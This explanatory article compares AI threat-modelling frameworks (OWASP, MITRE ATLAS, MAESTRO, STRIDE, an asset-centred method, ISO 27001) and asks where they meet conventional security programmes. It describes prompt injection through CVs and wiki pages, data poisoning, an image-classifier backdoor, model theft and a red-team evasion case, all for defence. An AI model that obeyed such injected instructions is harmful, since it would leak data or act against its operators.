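# Where AI threat modelling ends and existing information security controls begin

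## Threat models, security programmes and the parts of an AI system

Threat modelling means examining a system to work out how someone could attack it and what its builders should do in response. Engineers developed the practice for ordinary software and now also apply it to systems that contain a machine-learning model, such as chatbots, fraud detectors and programs that act on a user's behalf. The result is an AI threat model, a structured account of the system's parts, how an attacker could harm it and what the organisation is doing about each attack.

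Few organisations write an AI threat model from scratch. Most already have people who install software updates, manage accounts and monitor laptops and servers for intruders, and the threat model's writers rely on that work. The baseline is the set of controls these writers assume are in place and working. Somebody has to decide where the baseline ends and the threat model's own work begins, which is difficult because security staff and threat modellers use different vocabularies and often work in different departments.

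### Four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, describes threat modeling as analysing representations of a system, such as diagrams, to identify security and privacy concerns. It organises the work around four questions, whose wording developed between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* why each question is worded as it is. The example here is a chatbot that answers employees' questions from company documents.

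Teams usually answer the question *What are we working on?* with a data-flow diagram, which shows components as boxes and the data passing between them as arrows, though Shostack accepts any drawing that gets people to agree. He objects to the variant "What are we building?" because it implies that a team must analyse the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. The word "we" also limits the analysis to the team's own work. One team often builds a mobile app while another builds the servers behind it, and each can best deal with threats to its own part. For the chatbot, the answer might be a web page where staff type questions, a search over company documents, and a language model hosted by a supplier.

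Asking *What can go wrong?* lets a team look for problems without arguing over what counts as a threat. Teams that want more structure can use STRIDE, a list of six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends STRIDE for novices but warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker.

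There is some disagreement over how much this question should cover for AI. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* includes accidents, such as users relying on a wrong answer. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that security threat modelling is poorly suited to measuring harms that the AI system itself causes, and assigns those to safety assessment. *AI Security Overview*, the opening page of an open guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, covers only manipulation by attackers. The narrower reading is more useful for deciding where AI threat modelling ends and a security programme begins, because patches and login checks do not protect users from a model that confidently gives wrong answers.

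Shostack lists four answers to the question *What are we going to do about it?* A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Taking payroll files out of the chatbot's search eliminates one risk, while filtering the answers only mitigates it. Shostack's list has always included acceptance, and Microsoft's own general guidance treats partial mitigations as worthwhile. Microsoft therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it says that traditional threat modelling assumes complete mitigation while AI threat modelling aims to limit the damage. It rightly notes that a failure that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service, so a low likelihood is a poor reason to drop a severe threat.

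Shostack uses the question "Did we do a good job?" to cover both whether the work was effective and whether it was efficient. The Manifesto uses "a good enough job" instead. Shostack thinks that wording helps beginners but draws attention away from slower evidence, such as whether penetration testers find fewer problems over the years.

### The working vocabulary

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a public glossary of definitions from official publications. Its broadest definition of *asset* is anything that has value to a person or organisation, which includes both the payroll file and the staff's trust in the chatbot. An AI-specific asset is one that exists only because the system uses AI, such as training data or the model itself.

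Most definitions in NIST's *threat* entry describe a circumstance or event that could harm an organisation through an information system, by unauthorised access, by destroying, disclosing or altering information, or by denial of service. For example, a former employee whose login still works and who could copy the payroll file is a threat. NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the attack surface as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. The chatbot's question box is one such point, and so is every shared folder that feeds its search.

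The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27000, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, an overview standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and risk as a combination of likelihood and consequence. OWASP distinguishes conventional controls from AI-specific ones. Encrypting the training database is conventional because the same measure would protect any database, whereas adding noise to the training set so that the model resists manipulation is AI-specific.

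A trust boundary separates parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Microsoft notes that calls across a trust boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and that the receiving side may have to treat incoming data as untrusted. In the chatbot, a trust boundary lies between the company's network and the supplier that hosts the model. The boundary between threat model and baseline instead divides work and responsibility, and it may not appear on any diagram.

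Microsoft also tells teams to check whether each security assumption in a design is correct and to consider what follows if it is not. Its examples include the assumptions that cloud services are trustworthy and that all authenticated users mean well. A baseline is a collection of such assumptions, and many threat models do not list them.

### What a security programme does all day

An information security management system (ISMS) is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and controls that an organisation uses to manage security. ISO/IEC 27001 sets the requirements for an ISMS, and an organisation can seek certification against them. ISO describes a continuous process in which staff plan measures based on risk assessments, train colleagues, monitor systems, audit for compliance and improve whatever falls short.

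Several related standards support it. *ISO/IEC 27000:2026*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists ISO/IEC 27002 for detailed guidance on controls and ISO/IEC 27005 for managing risk. ISO (2026) published a new edition of the overview standard, ISO/IEC 27000, in July. The standard used to serve mainly as a dictionary and now explains concepts and relationships.

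Three routine programmes do much of the work on which an AI threat model depends.

The patching team keeps a list of the organisation's software and compares it with newly published vulnerabilities. They decide which fixes are urgent, test them, install them and confirm that the installation worked. The list should include the chatbot's web server and any software library that loads a model, though someone has to tell the team that the library exists.

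Staff in the identity programme open an account when someone joins the organisation, change its permissions when that person changes roles, and close it when they leave. They also issue credentials to programs, require a second proof of identity at login, and periodically ask managers whether each person still needs the access on record.

Endpoint security protects laptops, phones and servers. The team installs monitoring software, encrypts disks, blocks known malware and investigates alerts. When a machine looks compromised, they cut it off from the network.

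All this work concerns software versions, accounts and machines. If an employee with a valid login and a fully patched laptop pastes a document into the chatbot, text in the document can manipulate the model without any of the three teams seeing anything unusual.

### Inside an AI system

OWASP warns that security reviews become difficult when reviewers treat "the AI" as one component. An AI product is a software system with data, one or more models, prompts, retrieval sources, tools and conventional infrastructure, and a conclusion about the model's security may not hold for the application around it. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, said that the vulnerability lies in the system rather than the model and that it is wrong-headed to hold model developers responsible. OWASP, however, assigns part of the responsibility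 to the model's supplier.

An AI system starts with training data, the examples from which the model learns, such as scanned claims, emails or a large share of the public web. The pipeline consists of the steps and tools that collect this data, train or adapt the model and put it into service. Much of a pipeline is ordinary software, such as storage, scripts, build servers and credentials.

Training produces the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. The weights are stored in files, and someone who copies the files and can work out how to run them has the model.

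Around the weights, the operator adds text. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the application attaches to every input, for example "answer only from company policy". A retrieval store holds documents for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application fetches relevant passages when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. OWASP divides the process into five stages:

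1. Ingestion, where the system collects files, wiki pages, tickets or emails.
2. Indexing, where software cuts them into chunks, converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and saves the result in a searchable store, often a vector database.
3. Retrieval, where a query pulls out the best-matching chunks.
4. Augmentation, where the application inserts those chunks into the prompt.
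5. Generation, where the model produces an answer.

The user sees only the question and the answer. Anyone who can edit a document at the first stage can influence what the model reads at the fourth.

An agent is an AI system whose model output triggers actions without a person approving each one. It acts through tools, which are functions the model can call, such as sending an email or updating a record. OWASP treats agency as a matter of degree, from a camera that recognises a face and opens a door to systems that plan, run in loops and act with no human intervention.

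Not every organisation has to secure all these parts. One that uses a supplier's hosted model still has to secure its own application, prompts, retrieved data, identities and tool permissions. If it runs a model from elsewhere on its own servers, it must also isolate and patch those servers, and if it trains or adapts a model, it is also responsible for the training data and the pipeline. OWASP observes that products often mix these three arrangements and advises recording responsibility for each component separately.

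### Four attacks

Prompt injection places instructions in a model's input to make the model act against its operator's intent. It works because, according to Microsoft, traditional software treats untrusted input as data, whereas an AI system receives conversation and instructions in a single stream. The user may type the injected instructions (direct injection), or the system may retrieve them in content such as a web page or a CV (indirect injection).

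In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model learns from to change its behaviour. OWASP also applies the term to tampering with a retrieval store, where a doctored document can later lead the model to present false information as fact.

In an evasion attack, the attacker uses crafted data, with no instructions in it, to make a model reach a wrong decision. For example, a spammer might add certain words to a message so that a filter passes it.

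Model theft means obtaining the model without permission. A thief can copy the weights from a development environment or a running server, or send the model many questions and use the answers to build an imitation.

Each of the four can happen with or without someone breaking into something. The table sorts some of the routes OWASP describes.

| Attack | With a break-in | Without a break-in |
|---|---|---|
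| Prompt injection | Take over an account that can edit documents in the retrieval store | Submit a CV with hidden instructions to a recruitment system |
| Data poisoning | Enter the training database and add false samples | Doctor a public source from which the organisation collects data |
| Evasion | Steal the model first, then rehearse against the copy unseen | Reword a spam message until the filter passes it |
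| Model theft | Copy the weights from a server | Collect large numbers of answers through normal use |

Conventional controls bear mainly on the middle column. The name of an attack is therefore a poor guide to which team should handle it.

### Work done twice, and work nobody does

Shostack's two senses of a good job correspond to two mistakes in drawing the boundary. The work is inefficient if the threat model repeats what the baseline already covers, and ineffective if there is a gap between the two.

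An example of the first would be a company that keeps its training data in cloud storage. The identity team reviews access to that storage every quarter. The AI team finds "theft of training data" on a list of AI threats, so it sets up its own register of approved readers and reviews it monthly. Both teams now do the same job, and their registers soon disagree about who may read the data. Work can also be needless without being duplicated. OWASP reports many cases of protection against threats that do not matter, such as defending training data from reconstruction when the data was never sensitive.

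The second failure is harder to spot. Suppose only managers can open the salary pages on the company wiki, and the staff chatbot searches a copy of that wiki. The AI team's threat model assigns access control to the identity programme. The identity team checks the vector store and finds one program account with a strong credential, which meets its standards. Neither team checks whether a search returns only pages that the person asking is allowed to read. OWASP says that vector stores rarely enforce the access rights of their source documents, so a junior employee who asks about pay bands may get an answer from the managers' pages. Deletion can fail in the same way, because removing a page from the wiki does not by itself remove its chunks from the vector store.

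This example is also hypothetical, but it fits what Microsoft reports hearing from many teams, that AI systems are more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. Leaving a threat uncovered is also more dangerous than duplicating work, because duplication shows up in a budget, while both sides think the uncovered threat has been handled.

One response is to model everything together. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a paper on attack testing, calls for threat modelling that covers both traditional and AI-specific weaknesses, and for closer work between the two communities. Shostack objects that as the scope widens, the people doing the analysis can act on a smaller share of it. His objection has force for a company with hundreds of systems, but the two teams could still keep separate threat models and meet to review the entries that involve both.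 For the chatbot, they would have to agree on who tests the search with a junior employee's account.

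## How AI threat-modelling frameworks set their scope

The two teams behind the staff chatbot need a list of threats before they can divide it between them. Teams usually take that list from a published framework, and their choice of framework determines which threats they never discuss.

Security frameworks and standards are easy to confuse. RAND's *Key Sources and Recommended Reading*, an appendix to a guide on AI security, lists ISO/IEC 27001 in the same table as a catalogue of attack techniques, a matrix of controls and a threat-modelling method for agents. These four serve different purposes, so a company could use them all at once, or adopt one and wrongly believe that it had covered what the others address.

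The frameworks follow three broad designs. OWASP and the research organisation MITRE extend existing security work to cover what AI adds. A method from researchers at Intel starts with the assets of one product and records assumptions about whatever the product takes in from outside. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tries to cover every layer of the stack, from the model to the infrastructure, users' devices and auditors' work.

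### Extending an existing programme

OWASP's open guide, the AI Exchange, has the clearest scope rule. OWASP expresses it as a sum:

*AI security = threats to AI-specific assets + threats to other assets*

The Exchange covers AI-specific assets and refers readers to other publications for the rest. It covers theft of training data but not a break-in to a database of user accounts, even if the training data and the database are on the same server. The Exchange would therefore give an organisation without a security programme only part of what it needs.

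The rule depends on knowing which assets are AI-specific. The OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* lists twelve:

1. Training data.
2. Validation data, which developers use to compare versions of a model while they build it.
3. Test data, which they keep back for a final check.
4. The model itself, meaning its weights or other parameters.
5. Hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose for training, such as the size of the network.
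6. Documentation of the models and of how developers made them, including experiments.
7. Model input.
8. Augmentation data, which the application adds to the input automatically, such as system prompts and retrieved documents.
9. Model output.
10. Intended model behaviour.
11. Training and test data from external sources.
12. Models from external sources.

OWASP tells organisations to add these assets, and the threats to them, to their existing programme. One of its examples is installing malware detection on the machines of engineers who work with sensitive training data. The endpoint team already knows how to install it, and the new inventory entry is the reason to include those machines.

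Intended behaviour differs from the other assets on the list because nobody can encrypt it or back it up. It is on the list because prompt injection and evasion are attacks on what the model does. Including it makes the scope harder to define, because attacks on behaviour can also harm conventional assets. For example, injected instructions could make an agent delete records from a customer database. OWASP covers this threat, although a literal reading of its scope would exclude it because the database is a conventional asset. Its threat overview lists damage to assets that are not AI-specific as one of six kinds of impact. In practice, the Exchange covers a threat if either the asset or the route to it is specific to AI.

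OWASP's list of twelve assets has no entry for an agent's tools, credentials or permissions, so a team that copied only that list into its inventory could miss the most dangerous part of an agent. OWASP discusses all three at length under its controls, where it treats both agents and RAG as places where existing threats concentrate.

The OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* says that AI systems are IT systems and can have ordinary weaknesses such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form field. OWASP leaves these weaknesses and the controls against them out of scope because many other sources cover them in depth. It does include conventional attacks that have AI-specific consequences, such as breaking into a server to alter a live model's parameters or tampering with a retrieval store.

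Even for these, the Exchange gives little detail on conventional controls. To protect the stored parameters of a running model, it recommends access control, checksums and encryption in a single sentence, then adds that a trusted execution environment (an isolated area of a processor) can help. Readers must already know how to run access control well.

AI threat-modelling frameworks go into detail where AI changes what a security team should do. For example, an incident team might rate the theft of a vector database as minor because the thieves took only lists of numbers. The OWASP AI Exchange cites reports of attackers using such numbers to recover 50 to 70 per cent of the words in sentences, and up to 92 per cent of short texts exactly. It therefore advises treating the source documents as exposed, which may also affect whether the company has to notify a regulator. A general incident-response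 manual would probably not contain this advice.

OWASP takes the same approach in a separate guide to threats against agents. The guide focuses on what is new about agents and relies on the AI Exchange and three of OWASP's "Top 10" lists of security risks for everything else. A team that adopts only this guide therefore also relies on the Exchange and, through it, on a security programme. The same question of what an organisation must already have applies to ISO/IEC 27090, ETSI EN 304 223 and the NIST overlays, which come from standards bodies.

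### MITRE ATLAS and ordinary intrusion

MITRE ATLAS extends MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that many security teams already use, which describes how attackers behave when they target a company's computers, networks and accounts. ATT&CK groups attackers' methods (techniques) under the goals they pursue at each stage (tactics). ATLAS uses the same structure for attacks on AI systems, and MITRE's *ATLAS Data* also includes mitigations and case studies.

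CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* reports that in one of those case studies, from 2020, Microsoft's own attack testers targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They sent it enough queries to build a working copy and looked for inputs that the copy got wrong. They used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused, without changing any code.

Two of ATLAS's tactics deal specifically with attacks on AI models. *AI Model Access* covers the level of access attackers have to a model, from sending queries to holding the weights. *AI Attack Staging* covers preparation, such as building a copy of the target model.

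The May 2026 release of the ATLAS matrix has 16 tactics, 14 of which come from ATT&CK, according to CyberDefenders, a training site for security analysts. These 14 include initial access, credential access and lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one machine to another. The two frameworks overlap because an intruder heading for an AI system behaves much like any other intruder until reaching the model. MITRE (2021) reported the same count when the ATLAS website launched.

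Seven-eighths of the tactics in ATLAS come from ATT&CK, but less of its content does. A tactic is only a goal, and a goal borrowed from ATT&CK can contain methods that make sense only against AI. To achieve persistence, which means keeping a foothold, an attacker might plant a poisoned dataset. For exfiltration, they might steal the model. Credential access, however, still means stealing account names and secrets.

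The goals in ATLAS are mostly those of ordinary intrusion, but the technique counts do not show what share of its current methods are ordinary. At launch ATLAS had 30 techniques, and MITRE said "several" were imported from ATT&CK. The May 2026 release has about 101, or about 170 with sub-techniques.

ATLAS links the tactics it shares with ATT&CK to their ATT&CK identifiers, which helps a team see where existing security controls may already apply. Before writing a new control for credential theft, for example, the AI team can ask security colleagues whether they already detect it. A team that works through all 16 columns of the ATLAS matrix without asking will duplicate much of the existing security baseline.

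ATT&CK is also expanding to cover AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that version 20, released in October, adds techniques that target or use AI. A threat model that assigns an attack to "the ATT&CK team" should therefore list the version of each catalogue used.

ATLAS provides a vocabulary and does not assign anything to an owner. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) describes this vocabulary as useful because teams without a shared one often overlook risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. ATLAS may also become easier to test against, as MITRE (2026) plans to release code that acts out attacks. The initial scenarios include prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

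### Starting from one product's assets

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) argues against starting with a catalogue of attacks such as ATLAS. A defender who starts this way picks an attack, checks at each step whether the product has a weakness that would allow it, and then repeats the process for the next attack. The work grows with every new attack that researchers publish. The method also assumes that the defender can see into every environment where part of the system was built or runs. Few can, because most products use datasets or models from elsewhere.

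In the bottom-up alternative, the team examines the product once, records what an attacker could do to each AI asset, and then checks many attacks against that record.

The Intel group sorts AI assets into eight types: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, hyperparameters, the criteria for validating or monitoring a model, and the results of that validation or monitoring. These results are sensitive because a report on where a model fails can help an attacker make it fail. OWASP's twelve entries overlap with these eight types. The main difference is that OWASP gives external data and models their own entries, whereas the Intel group treats origin as a separate question.

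The team records what an attacker could do to each asset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide the usual categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability into nine capabilities, because the three categories are too coarse for this purpose. Four capabilities concern reading: an attacker may read all of an asset, read part of it, infer things about it from the system's behaviour, or only observe when the system uses it. Another four concern writing: an attacker may change anything in the asset, change some things, influence it indirectly, or add material without being able to read what is there. The ninth is withholding the asset from its users.

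Contributing to an input matters more for AI than for most software. An attacker who can rewrite one tool's description cannot see the user's question or change the rest of the prompt. But the application copies that description into the prompt, so the attacker has contributed to the model's input, which is enough for prompt injection. The example also follows the method's general rule that control over a part usually gives weaker control over the whole.

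The analysis then proceeds in four steps.

1. For each stage of the pipeline that the team controls, list the AI assets there and work out which capabilities each known vulnerability would give an attacker.
2. For each asset that comes from outside, write down which capabilities an attacker may already have had over it, and justify any limits on that assumption.
3. Describe each attack by the weakest set of capabilities that makes it possible.
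4. Compare the attacks with the combined record from the first two steps, which the authors call the adversary footprint.

An attack is in scope if, for every capability it requires, the footprint includes a capability that concerns the same asset and is at least as strong. If any requirement is unmet, the attack is out of scope, and the team records which one.

Their main example is a backdoor in an image classifier that blocks offensive advertisements. The attacker adds a hidden pattern to training images labelled as harmless, so that the trained model lets through any advertisement with that pattern. To do this, the attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and make limited changes to the images the classifier later receives. An outsider can do both if the company trains on images from the public and anyone can buy advertising space. If the company's own staff produce every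 training image, an outsider can't contribute to the training data unless some vulnerability allows it.

The method's main advantage is that teams can reuse the same record for the next attack. They still need a catalogue, because the comparison can find only attacks that someone has already broken down into requirements, and the paper describes its collection of attacks as still in development. It accepts that the two approaches complement each other and suggests that ATLAS could add the required capabilities to its entries. Its support comes from worked examples rather than a trial of whether teams find more threats this way, so the claimed saving of effort is plausible but unmeasured.

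The treatment of outside components bears most directly on where a threat model should stop. Assuming that an attacker may have had full control over any model the company downloaded would put nearly every attack in scope. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues let the team narrow this assumption if it gives a reason, such as a record of the model's origin and history, its producer's reputation, or wide use and study of the model. A traceable history is a better reason than the producer's reputation because it is evidence about the particular file and not only about the company that made it.

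Under this method, teams state their assumptions about the components a product uses and take conventional vulnerabilities from their existing threat model. The method has no step for checking whether the company's own patching or account reviews work, but a team could add one. An entry for a staff chatbot might read: "Outsiders cannot write to the vector store, because only one program account has write access and the identity team reviews it each quarter." Somebody could then check whether the review took place.

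### Covering the whole stack

The Cloud Security Alliance has two products with a wider scope. One is MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework for AI agents that includes conventional infrastructure. It divides a system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, observability, compliance and the wider ecosystem of agents.

MAESTRO's supporters argue that the worst attacks pass through several layers. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, examine an assistant that can run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. Their source-code scanner, TITO, found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats.

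The scanner's top finding was an exposed key for the model supplier's service, which they admit any scanner would catch. They were more interested in what happened to a user's message. The application passed it to the model without checks, the model's reply determined which tool to run, and the tool ran with the application's full privileges, with no permission checks at any step. A successful prompt injection would therefore give an outsider roughly the same access as a user logged in to the server, plus access to the database and a channel for sending data out. The assistant also saved its conversations, so malicious instructions could affect later sessions.

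Four other findings were of medium severity. Each was an unchecked transfer of data between two components, and a busy team might postpone fixing any one of them. Together, they meant that data was not validated anywhere between the user and the database.

This example shows well that severity depends on the chain, but it is weaker evidence for MAESTRO because Leath and Huang wrote the article to present their own tool and chose an assistant with no internal checks. They say that missing validation between layers is the most common gap in the dozens of agent codebases they have scanned, but they give no counts. The scanner focuses on the first three layers, and they expect the other four to require information from running systems. They also place tool execution in layer 3 in one passage and layer 4 in another. If the framework's advocates can put the same step in two layers, the layers will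 not determine which team is responsible for it.

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix lists the controls an organisation should have in place and leaves the analysis of particular attacks to other methods. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, released in June 2026, covers 18 domains, from audit and assurance to universal endpoint management (the administration of staff laptops, phones and other devices). No other framework discussed here has a separate domain for endpoint management.

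The Matrix divides each control by role. For independent assessments, an AI provider must engage a qualified assessor at least once a year, while a customer reviews the provider's report and raises any gaps that matter for its own use. The company with the staff chatbot is a customer of whoever hosts its model. It probably cannot examine the model, but it could follow this guidance without doing so.

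Because the Matrix is so broad, it repeats some existing security controls. Its first control requires an audit policy that the organisation reviews at least annually. Nothing in that requirement is specific to AI, and a company with an ISMS already audits its security. The Cloud Security Alliance advises aligning the policy with standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, so it would make sense for the company to use its existing audit policy. If it instead asked a new AI team to complete all 18 domains of the Matrix, the team would write a second audit policy.

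### STRIDE and Microsoft's guidance

The system diagram sets the scope of a STRIDE analysis. A team applies STRIDE's six threat categories to the components and boundaries in the diagram, so if the diagram omits the training pipeline, the analysis will too. To cover AI, teams add components such as models and retrieval stores to the diagram, or add categories to STRIDE. TITO, for example, combines STRIDE-LM, which adds lateral movement as a seventh category, with the layers of MAESTRO.

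Many AI attacks fit STRIDE's original six categories. A doctored wiki page is tampering, a leaked salary is information disclosure, and an injected instruction that makes an agent use its operator's privileges is elevation of privilege. Evasion fits less well, because a spammer who rewords a message to get past a filter has not altered any stored data or pretended to be someone else.

Leath and Huang raise a more serious objection. They argue that STRIDE works well when trust boundaries are stable, whereas an agent's model decides while running which boundaries to cross. This is only partly right, because developers choose which tools to give an agent. A diagram can therefore show every boundary the agent is able to cross, but not every order in which it might cross them. An agent that makes ten calls using five tools has 5^10 possible sequences, nearly ten million. OWASP likewise accepts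 that designers cannot list all of an agent's workflows in advance, and it calls for limits and monitoring while the agent runs. Designers can still use STRIDE to identify where those limits should go. Because this use of STRIDE adds AI to an established method, it belongs with the frameworks that extend existing work.

Microsoft's AI guidance is closer to the Intel method because it tells teams to start with assets rather than attacks. It defines assets more broadly, though, and includes users' safety and their trust in the system, which are not among OWASP's twelve assets or the Intel group's eight types. Microsoft includes them because teams tend to under-protect abstract assets such as trust, although failures involving them do the most lasting damage.

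The guidance also treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary. An application may retrieve a document, summarise it, store the summary and reuse it a week later, and at each step developers may assume that somebody else has checked the content. For the staff chatbot, this would mean drawing each step between the wiki page and the prompt, rather than the single arrow that many diagrams would use.

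Microsoft, like OWASP, says AI systems still need conventional controls such as encryption, patching and secure coding, in addition to techniques like adversarial testing. It calls threat modelling a shared responsibility of engineering, product and design teams but gives no rule for dividing the work.

### The frameworks compared

The table sets the frameworks side by side. "Accidents" means harm without an attacker.

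| Framework | Unit of analysis | Models, agents, data flows and pipelines | Stated exclusions | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | AI-specific asset | All four; agents and RAG count as cases of existing threats | Conventional threats without AI-specific consequences | Outside the threat list; a wider AI governance programme covers them |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's tactic and technique | Models, agents and pipelines; data flows only as steps in an attack | None for conventional attacks, many of which it shares with ATT&CK | Not covered; every entry describes an attacker |
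| Asset-centred method (Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues) | Asset and the attacker's capability over it | All four, within the product | The inside of systems that supply components; assumptions take their place | Not covered |
| MAESTRO | Layer, and chains across layers | All four, with an emphasis on agents | None stated by Leath and Huang, though their scanner concentrates on layers 1 to 3 | Leath and Huang discuss attacks |
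| AI Controls Matrix | Control, divided by role | Controls for those who build, provide or use AI; no method for tracing data flows | Concerned with language models and other generative AI | Partly; audits consider bias and the safety of outputs |
| STRIDE with AI additions | Component or trust boundary | Whatever the diagram shows; weak on long chains of agent actions | None of its own | Not a category |
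| Microsoft's AI guidance | Asset, including safety and trust | Strong on prompts, agents and data flows; brief on training pipelines | None stated | Covered alongside attacks |

Only OWASP and the Intel group set an explicit boundary. OWASP separates AI-specific assets from other assets, while the Intel group uses the boundary of the product. For example, OWASP counts a downloaded model as an AI-specific asset, so it covers threats to the model, including those that arise at the supplier. The Intel method treats the supplier's systems as outside the product, and the team doing the threat modelling writes down its assumptions about the model the supplier provided.

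The column on accidents matters to anyone who reports to a board, because a company could complete an ATLAS exercise without considering what happens when staff believe an AI system's wrong answer. Someone outside that exercise needs to be responsible for this kind of harm.

### Extension against whole-stack coverage

The best argument for extending existing security controls to AI is that most of the work is already done. OWASP says that most controls against AI threats are conventional ones unless an organisation trains its own model. The OWASP AI Exchange sees no need for a separate secure-development framework for AI and prefers to include AI engineers in the practices that other developers follow. Extension also keeps ownership clear. The identity team continues to own access, including access to the vector store, so nobody has to work out whether a problem account counts as an AI account.

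The objection to frameworks that extend an existing security programme is that they do not check whether the programme works. OWASP's sum is correct only if someone is dealing with the other assets, and even a good programme can miss what AI has changed. The OWASP AI Exchange itself warns that standard application security tests can fail to detect exposed secrets and vulnerable packages in AI development environments. It also notes that ISO/IEC 27002's controls cover technical and operational security only partly and at a high level. The leaked salary pages in the earlier example were a failure of this kind.

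How much this matters depends on the organisation. A bank with a mature security programme can fix the problem fairly easily by telling each team which new assets it now protects and asking for evidence. A ten-person company with no patching routine has no such programme to extend, and if it relied on OWASP's list it would overestimate how much it had covered.

The argument for whole-stack models is that attacks cross the boundaries between teams. According to CyberDefenders, an attack on an AI system usually begins with an ordinary intrusion, such as phishing for a password, and moves to AI-specific methods once the attacker reaches the model. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe a similar route, in which an attacker uses a conventional code-injection flaw to change a model's input and carry out a prompt injection. Even OWASP advises builders of agents to assume that a weakness in one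 layer can spread to others. When separate teams each examine half of such an attack, both may reasonably conclude that their half is minor.

One framework does not have to contain every layer, because teams can trace an attack chain across a boundary if they describe what crosses it in the same terms. The links between ATLAS and ATT&CK serve this purpose, as do the Intel group's capabilities. For example, a hardware specialist can report that a fault lets an attacker briefly alter a model's weights, and an AI specialist can work out which attacks that enables without understanding the fault.

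Analysing the whole stack also creates a lot of work. TITO produced 204 recommendations for what Leath and Huang call a moderately complex agent. They defend the number on the grounds that the tool ranks its recommendations and that securing the data layer dealt with nearly half of the threats. The measures they name for that layer, encryption and secrets management, are conventional controls. A competent security baseline would therefore have dealt with almost half of the threats in their example without AI expertise, but the check between the model's output and the tools would still have been missing.

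For an organisation with a working security programme, extending that programme to cover AI is the better default, because it gives each asset an owner and avoids a second set of routine controls. For any system whose model can act through tools, the teams involved should also analyse the full chain together. The staff chatbot only answers questions, so its chain is short, from a wiki page to the vector store to a reply. If the company later lets it send email, a hidden instruction in a wiki page could make it email salary data to an outsider, and the AI, identity and email teams would have to trace that path together. A company without patching or identity programmes should build those first, and a broad catalogue such as the AI Controls Matrix is a reasonable place to start.

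## What ISO 27001 and other baseline standards are assumed to supply

Frameworks that extend an existing security programme depend on that programme working, but the people who write an AI threat model can seldom inspect it themselves. They usually hear from the security department or a supplier's salesperson that the company is certified to ISO/IEC 27001, and then assume that encryption, patching and account reviews are taken care of. The certificate can support that assumption only for the parts of the business it covers, and many companies set that scope before they began any AI work.

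### How ISO/IEC 27001 works

ISO/IEC 27001 sets out how an organisation must run its security programme and leaves it to choose most of the actual controls.

The organisation decides where its ISMS applies and records this in a scope statement, which normally names services, departments and sites. It has to consider how its work connects with that of other organisations, such as a supplier that hosts its chatbot's model. The standard sets no minimum scope, so a company with ten products can choose to certify just the one its largest customer asked about.

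Within that scope, staff identify risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They estimate how likely and how serious each risk is, and assign it an owner. The standard has no list of threats to work from, and OWASP notes that its companion on risk management, ISO/IEC 27005, does not mention AI-specific threats. Staff will therefore add prompt injection to the risk register only if one of them knows about it.

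Risk treatment means choosing what to do about each risk, and the options are much the same as the four on Shostack's list. An organisation that wants to reduce a risk decides which controls it needs, drawing on any source. It then checks them against Annex A of the standard, a reference list of 93 controls, to make sure it has not overlooked any it needs. The risk's owner has to approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

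Annex A of ISO 27001 gives each control only a sentence or two. ISO/IEC 27002 uses the same numbering and explains how to carry out each control. Controls 5.1 to 5.37 are organisational, such as policies and supplier agreements. Controls 6.1 to 6.8 concern people, 7.1 to 7.14 are physical, and 8.1 to 8.34 are technological.

The organisation records the results in the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, its reasons for including them, whether each one is in place, and its justification for leaving out any control in Annex A. A company that writes no software might leave out control 8.25, on secure development. The organisation can also add controls that are not in Annex A. The company with the staff chatbot could add one that requires every search to follow the wiki's permissions, and its auditors could then examine that control like any other.

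A certification body audits all this before it issues a certificate, usually returns every year, and renews the certificate every three years after a fuller audit. Its auditors sample the evidence to confirm that the organisation runs its ISMS as the standard requires. They do not test whether a particular chatbot resists attack.

### Where a certificate can miss the AI environment

Suppose a logistics company holds a certificate for "development and hosting of the parcel-tracking platform". Two years later, its data scientists open a separate cloud account and train a demand-forecasting model there. The certificate is genuine, but nobody has assessed the account that holds the training data.

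OWASP's *Development-time threats* points out that ISO 27001 does not explicitly cover the security of development environments. An ISMS can still cover them, but widening its scope is not enough. Someone also has to add the AI-specific assets to the asset list for that environment and consider the threats to them.

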